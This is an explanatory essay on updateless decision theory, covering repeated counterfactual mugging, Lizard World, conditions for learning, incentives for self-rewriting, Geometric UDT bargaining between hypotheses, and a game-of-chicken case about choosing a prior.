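Abram Demski's 2024 essay defending open-minded updatelessness begins with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor tosses a fair coin once, and it lands tails. Every week from then on, he asks the agent for $100 because of that same toss. If the coin had landed heads, he would have paid the agent $10,000 every week in which he predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

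Paying is worth the same $4,950 each week under the original prior as in the single case, so an updateless agent pays forever. This agent is not mistaken about the coin, unlike the one that kept paying for a coin with two tails. Demski still expected many readers who would happily pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more foolish still if the predictor used a digit of pi. Dai did not feel this way, and another commenter thought the case was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share his view.

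### Lizard World

He thought his other example made the point better. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and 50% to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. Updating agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so the lizards reward only those who would refuse on Earth.

The policy of paying on Earth is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100) = $2,475. The policy of refusing is worth half the lizards' reward, so refusing is better if that reward exceeds $4,950. The agent then refuses even though it can see that it is on Earth, because what it sees doesn't change the weight it gives to Lizard World.

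A lower prior probability raises the amount the lizards have to offer but doesn't remove the problem. At 1%, they have to offer more than $490,050, and at one in a million, about $4.95 billion. A low prior protects the agent only if there is a limit to how much a reward can be worth to it.

People who hold that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging are therefore assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior bears on the choice. Demski finds this implausible for a realistic agent, which needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, because a broad prior contains many strange worlds. One commenter objected that worlds that reward refusing to pay might be balanced by worlds that punish it. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that everything would cancel. Unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, he expects many of the agent's choices to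 depend more on worlds it isn't in than on what it knows about its own.

### Two conditions for learning

Demski stated two conditions that an agent might meet in order to learn. Let P₀ be its original prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ after n steps of updating on what the agent actually observes.

- **Learning-UDT** (UDT stands for updateless decision theory): for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility by Pₙ.
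- **Eventual Learning**: at each time t, the agent does what an updateless agent with the prior P_f(t) would do, where f(t) keeps increasing without limit.

Learning-UDT covers n = 0, so the agent must eventually always act as its original prior, P₀, recommends. It must also eventually always act as every later Pₙ recommends, which is possible only if their recommendations come to agree. With the weekly coin, P₀ recommends paying forever, while any Pₙ that takes the toss into account recommends refusing forever, so no agent that faces this predictor can meet the condition. In effect, Learning-UDT requires a prior under which no merely possible world permanently influences the agent's choices. Demski left open whether anyone can build such a prior that is also rich enough for the agent to learn when it faces an ordinary mugging.

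Eventual Learning is easier to meet, because the agent may judge by knowledge much older than what it now has. Suppose that in week t it judges by what it knew in week f(t), where f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, and that it saw the coin land in week 10. It stops paying in week 1,024, after 1,014 payments. But if the predictor tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, since each toss is more recent than the knowledge by which it judges.

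Demski used Eventual Learning to show what an agent with a fixed prior may lack, but he did not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. Soto favors something similar, in which a small reasoner that learns slowly sets policies for a much more capable one. He thinks this is closer to how real agents work, and that the problems it can't solve have no solution.

### Are good priors enough?

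Dai asked why updateless agents need special treatment. An updating agent might believe that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. If the remedy is a reasonable prior that gives such gods very little weight, the same remedy should work for lizards.

Demski replied that evidence can also change an updating agent's credence in a god, and that people can correct its estimates of what an action is worth. Neither helps an updateless agent, which goes only by the prior probability. His reply is weak for Dai's god, who leaves no evidence until the agent is dead. It is much stronger for the lizards, since an updating agent can rule out Lizard World by looking around, while an updateless agent will keep seeking the lizards' reward even after it has looked.

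Dai also said that he doesn't regard priors as purely subjective, and that working out what they should be is a task for philosophy. This brings him close to Demski, whose main claim is that we are still finding out which prior is correct. Even if we knew exactly what humans value and how to build an updateless AI to pursue it, we would still have to give it a prior. With a very broad prior, it would sacrifice things we care about for the sake of worlds we don't believe in. Giving it our own seems better, but we don't know precisely what ours is. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of them would be catastrophic as judged by the correct one. We would want the AI to find out which was correct and use that. Demski argues that we are in the same position, so we shouldn't be updateless about which prior is correct either.

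A commenter gave a case that seems to need no such exception. One of two envelopes holds $100, the other brings a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An ordinary updateless AI with enough time will do the calculation and open the right envelope, because that is the best policy according to its prior. Demski accepted that many kinds of learning work like this. They fail when one hypothesis places a value on what the agent would do if a different hypothesis were true, as in the lizard example.

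### The incentive to rewrite oneself again

An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that any agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. The weekly coin shows how this would happen under Eventual Learning. In week 11, the agent still judges by what it knew before the toss, so it values each future payment at $4,950. It can foresee that it will stop paying in week 1,024, so if it can rewrite itself, it will remove the rule that would make it stop.

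This doesn't follow if the agent trusts its later beliefs more than its present ones. A person can defer to a better-informed friend without knowing what the friend thinks, and an agent can defer to its future self in the same way. The critic answers that the agent could then keep a fixed prior and adopt a policy that prescribes an action for each set of beliefs it might come to hold. Demski replies that the future self's mind may be at least as large as the present one, so the agent can't work through everything its future self might believe.

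He also said in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents avoid rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues have since supplied one, assuming that an agent's results depend only on what it does and not on how it comes to do it. For every policy that includes rewriting, another produces the same outward behavior without it. The two are worth the same, so an agent that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For Dai's first version, which chooses one output at a time, they also have to assume that the agent never gets stuck with a policy it could improve only by changing several outputs together.

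They found the result for whole policies unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything in advance and no earlier self has to trust a later one. The proof also doesn't show that a stable agent has the right prior, since an agent that refuses on Earth for the sake of the lizards has no reason to rewrite itself either.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's essay gave reasons for open-mindedness but no definite rule. He proposed one in *Geometric UDT* (2025), which begins with an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value only rainbows or only puppies. It will learn which within three seconds of being switched on. It can then fill its world with rainbows, worth 100 if humans value them, or with puppies, worth 90 if humans value those.

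If each set of values concerns only the actual world, an updateless AI learns what humans want, because under its prior, making whatever they value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. But suppose rainbow lovers would also want rainbows in the world where humans love puppies, and puppy lovers would also want puppies in the world where humans love rainbows. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making what people value in each world is still worth 95, so the updateless AI fills the world with rainbows even after finding out that people wanted puppies.

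Demski's rule treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they fail to agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do, which here is worth 90 if humans value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. The AI looks for the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this default. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90, so the bargain excludes that policy. The resulting policy is still the best by some prior, but Demski distinguishes this "fair" prior from the "honest" one that records the AI's actual credences.

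A commenter objected that if people care equally about both worlds, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that it should if the even odds describe a mixture of things we value, but he thinks they describe our uncertainty about which one we value. In that case, his rule guarantees a decent result whichever it is. He conceded that the rule achieves nothing beyond the default if two of the hypotheses assign us exactly opposite values, since no policy can then improve on the default under both.

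His 2024 essay had applied a bargain of this kind to the weekly coin. An agent with $500 will receive five requests for payment, and it maximizes the product of its final holdings on heads and on tails. Paying twice gives $20,500 × $300 = 6.15 million, slightly more than the 6.1 million from paying three times. Paying every time gives zero. Demski took this as a sign that an agent can get some of the benefits of updatelessness without giving up too much. Soto answered that the agent merely updates in some decisions and not in others, and still has to choose in each one.

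Demski does not discuss Alice's case, but applying the rule to her gives a strange result, because the answer depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. An updating Alice yields when she sees a dare, so her default payoff is −1 against either kind of driver. If the two kinds are separate hypotheses, the bargain rules out always daring, however rare crazy drivers are, because always daring does worse than the default against a crazy driver. If there is a single hypothesis, that 5% of drivers are crazy, always daring gets her −0.5 and the bargain allows it. Demski suggests weighting the gains by probability so that the division matters less, but no weighting turns the loss against a crazy driver into a gain.

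### Six priors and one earlier dare

Suppose Alice rewrites herself to judge her policies by one of six priors, after a driver has already forecast her behavior and decided to dare. The table assumes she treats his dare as depending on her policy whenever the prior leaves open whether he dared. If she ranked policies by their causal effects, her vantage point would also have to come before his forecast. "Dares if crazy drivers are rare" means she dares if the prior puts p(C) below 1/10.

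| Prior | Her answer to the earlier dare | Who could know this prior | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own at the rewriting | Yields if she already knew of the dare; otherwise dares if crazy drivers are rare | Alice, and anyone who examines her closely at that time | Drivers can get their way by telling her before she rewrites herself |
| Her builders' | Yields if they knew of the dare; otherwise dares if crazy drivers are rare | The builders, and anyone who has studied their work | It preserves their mistakes, and they may disagree with one another |
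| An ur-prior | Dares if crazy drivers are rare | Nobody, unless there is only one and someone identifies it | With no evidence about drivers, p(C) could be almost anything |
| A simplicity prior | Dares if crazy drivers are rare and no imagined world rewards yielding enough | Anyone can state the rule, but nobody can calculate it exactly | Lizard World |
| An early reasoner's | Yields if it had worked out or seen the dare; otherwise dares if crazy drivers are rare | Anyone who can run the same reasoner to the same stage | Its beliefs are crude, and the choice of stage is arbitrary |
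| An open-mindedly revised prior | Dares if time 0 came before his forecast and crazy drivers are rare by the revised prior | Nobody in advance, including Alice | Others can influence which ideas occur to her |

Alice's own prior when she rewrites herself is the easiest to know, but it protects her least. Her builders' prior is earlier but may be badly out of date. This need not matter if they were unsure how common crazy drivers are, because her policy could then respond to the number of crashes she has seen, much as Dai's AI responds to the balls drawn from its urn. If they were certain that 5% of drivers are crazy, no number of crashes will change what she does.

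A simplicity prior weights each world by the length of the shortest program that generates it, halving the weight for each extra bit. If a world with lizards takes 20 more bits to describe than one without them, it gets about a millionth of the weight. An updateless agent will still refuse the mugging if the lizard world's reward for refusing is above roughly $5.2 billion, though the small weight may be why a simplicity prior looks safe.

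Open-minded revision has a drawback even for agents that update. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) proposed a way for a Bayesian to add new statistical hypotheses while learning. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an agent using this method loses the standard guarantee that its beliefs will eventually merge with the true hypothesis. They offer a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee. An updateless agent is worse off because it doesn't let evidence correct a bad revision at all.

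The loss from a wrong prior depends on the game. Alice loses at most 1 point a race if she yields when she should have dared, but up to 9 if she dares when she should have yielded. If she is unsure which prior to trust, this is a reason to choose one that makes crazy drivers more common. In Retro Blackmail, giving in is the worse mistake, since a system can lose up to $100 million by wrongly paying and at most $50 million by wrongly resisting. An agent that may face both games therefore can't rely on a general rule of caution to choose its prior.

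Just as Alice could deter the drivers by hiding her history, an ur-prior that nobody can identify will deter them if enough of the plausible candidate priors make crazy drivers rare.

### Facing facts about an earlier dare

Under Eventual Learning, the state of knowledge from which Alice judges moves forward without limit, while under retroactive updatelessness it stays at 5 pm. She can't satisfy both forever, because an agent that eventually accepts every fact will eventually accept that the driver dared.

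In a single race this makes little difference. She sees the dare at 8 pm and answers it at once, so she still dares if the knowledge she judges by lags a few hours behind. Now suppose that the driver decided to dare before she rewrote herself, that he will race her every evening forever, and that he has the same payoffs as she does and values each evening at 99.9% of the one before. If he always swerves, he loses 1 every evening, for a discounted total of 1,000. If he always dares, he loses 10 every evening until she gives in and nothing afterwards, which comes to more than 1,000 if she holds out for at least 106 evenings.

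An Alice who judges from 106 evenings back therefore deters him. If he is crazy and she discounts as he does, she loses about 906 more by holding out than by yielding from the start, whereas she would lose 9,000 more by never giving in. She gains 1,000 by deterring a normal driver, so holding out for 106 evenings is worthwhile if p(C) is below about 52%, and never giving in is worthwhile only if it is below 10%. Yudkowsky's reply to Soto implies that an updateless Alice who had foreseen the repeated races at 5 pm could have chosen this plan without any rule that makes her accept what she has learned.

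A rule that makes Alice treat facts as settled on a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the driver's patience. A driver who values each evening at 99.99% of the one before will outlast her unless she resists for 1,054 evenings. He may not have to crash at all, because the schedule starts when she learns of the dare, not at the first race. Under the logarithmic rule, a dare she hears about in week 10 becomes a settled fact in week 1,024, and if they first race after that, she yields immediately. He gets his way by committing early and making sure she knows, as drivers could with a causal Alice before 7 pm.

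Some commenters on Soto's and Demski's essays proposed that an agent should update on everything it calculates and nothing it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Alice would never yield to a driver she saw dare, but would yield to one whose dare she had worked out from his code. Soto objected that there is no sharp line between calculated and observed facts, and that other agents might still gain by ignoring some of their own calculations.

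Demski's idea that we are still finding out which prior is correct suggests another approach. Alice could go on judging from 5 pm, never treating the dare as settled, while revising her view of how common crazy drivers were to begin with. She could also decide that Lizard World never deserved half of her prior. But if she drops Lizard World because she has looked around and found no lizards, she has let evidence into her prior. By the same reasoning, she can raise her estimate of how common crazy drivers were when one seems to be in front of her, and a normal driver who expects this will dare.
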